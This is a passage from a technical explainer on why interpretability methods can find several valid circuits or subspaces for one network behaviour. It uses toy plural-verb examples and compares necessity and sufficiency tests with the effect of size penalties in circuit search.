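- a single circuit had several valid interpretations
- several algorithms had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%
- a single algorithm had an IIA of 100% in several different subspaces.

The last result is the most relevant to subspaces, but the criteria didn't include removal. The circuits only had to be faithful, and IIA measures only transfer. The study therefore shows that each half of the joint criterion can fail to select a unique explanation on its own, but it doesn't show that the two can fail together.

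The two 2026 papers respond to this work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat their results as evidence that the problem persists in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* agrees about non-uniqueness, but argues that the small networks are better evidence about how representations overlap than about circuits in transformers.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different subspaces as two incompatible explanations, while Bayat Makou and colleagues treat different circuits that carry out the same computation as one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits are therefore further evidence of non-uniqueness under the first standard, but evidence against it under the second.

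Méloux and colleagues question whether explanations need to be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Stricter criteria matter more to someone who wants to understand how the network produces its behaviour.

### Why two separate copies can't both pass

Suppose two perpendicular subspaces of the same activation, P₁ and P₂, are each sufficient for the behaviour, meaning that the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Ablating only P₁ leaves P₂ and the rest of the activation intact. Unless the rest interferes, the behaviour continues, so P₁ isn't necessary. By the same argument, P₂ isn't necessary either.

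If no other part carries the signal, the two subspaces pass both tests only when taken together, as in the max(a, b) network. Any larger subspace containing both will usually pass too, so complete removal doesn't give a unique answer without a limit on size.

The argument applies to parallel copies of the information, but not to successive stages of one route. If the subject's number passes through one coordinate in layer 5 and then another in layer 6, removing the first also removes the information from the second. Each coordinate can therefore be both necessary and sufficient, even though the two don't overlap.

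It also assumes that both tests use values from the same pair of runs. Suppose a network chooses a plural verb when a + b is above 1.5, where a and b are 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. Setting either coordinate to zero in a plural run makes the verb singular. Copying one coordinate from a plural run into a singular run leaves the verb singular, but adding 2 to that coordinate makes it plural. If the transfer test allows changes that large, the a and b directions can each pass both tests, even though they are perpendicular.

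### Overlapping parts that all pass

Even when two separate copies can't both pass, several overlapping parts can all pass. Suppose a network has three units, a, b and c, each 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and chooses a plural verb when at least two of them are 1.

| Part | Verb when restored in a singular run | Verb when removed from a plural run | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one unit | Singular | Plural | No |
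| a and b | Plural | Singular | Yes |
| a and c | Plural | Singular | Yes |
| b and c | Plural | Singular | Yes |
| All three | Plural | Singular | Yes |

Each pair of units is both necessary and sufficient. Any two of these pairs share a unit, but no unit is in all three. Repeated searches could therefore find different correct circuits with no unit common to all of them. In the largest Pythia model, edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while edges found in most conditions kept nearly all of it.

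There is even more choice among directions. Suppose the network chooses a plural verb when a + b + c is above 1.5. The three units always change together, so singular and plural runs differ along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 1)/√3. If a direction is at an angle θ to this diagonal, patching it from a plural run into a singular run raises the sum by 3cos²θ. Removing it from a plural run lowers the sum by the same amount. Both interventions change the verb if 3cos²θ is above 1.5, which is true for every angle below 45°. Infinitely many directions therefore pass both tests.

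If the tests required an exact match to the whole-state effect, only the diagonal would pass in this example. But in Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, two directions would pass. If we add a third dimension that neither varies nor affects the output, a continuous ring of directions would pass, including some that lie partly in the unused dimension. More prompt pairs could rule out some of these directions, provided the new pairs don't all impose the same condition.

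### What the size penalty decides

Researchers usually choose the smallest part that passes, but which part is smallest depends on how they measure size. In the example with three units, the three pairs tie under a penalty on the number of units. Under a penalty on the number of dimensions, a single direction scores better than any pair, because one dimension is enough to pass both tests, but all the directions within 45° of the diagonal still tie.

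The circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* illustrate the same problem. The loss penalises edges but not components, so each circuit for names uses only about 4% of GPT-2 Small's edges but around 70% of its components. A penalty on components could select quite different circuits.

As with DiscoGP's loss, a large penalty can make the search leave out a redundant copy of the signal. If the copies differ in size, the search keeps the smaller one, and the result fails the removal test. A small result therefore isn't evidence that the network has only one copy.

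If the copies are the same size and the penalty is large, the result depends on the random starting point. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This filters out edges that one search includes by chance, but it can also discard real copies. If half the runs find one copy and half find the other, neither appears in most runs, although each can produce the behaviour by itself.
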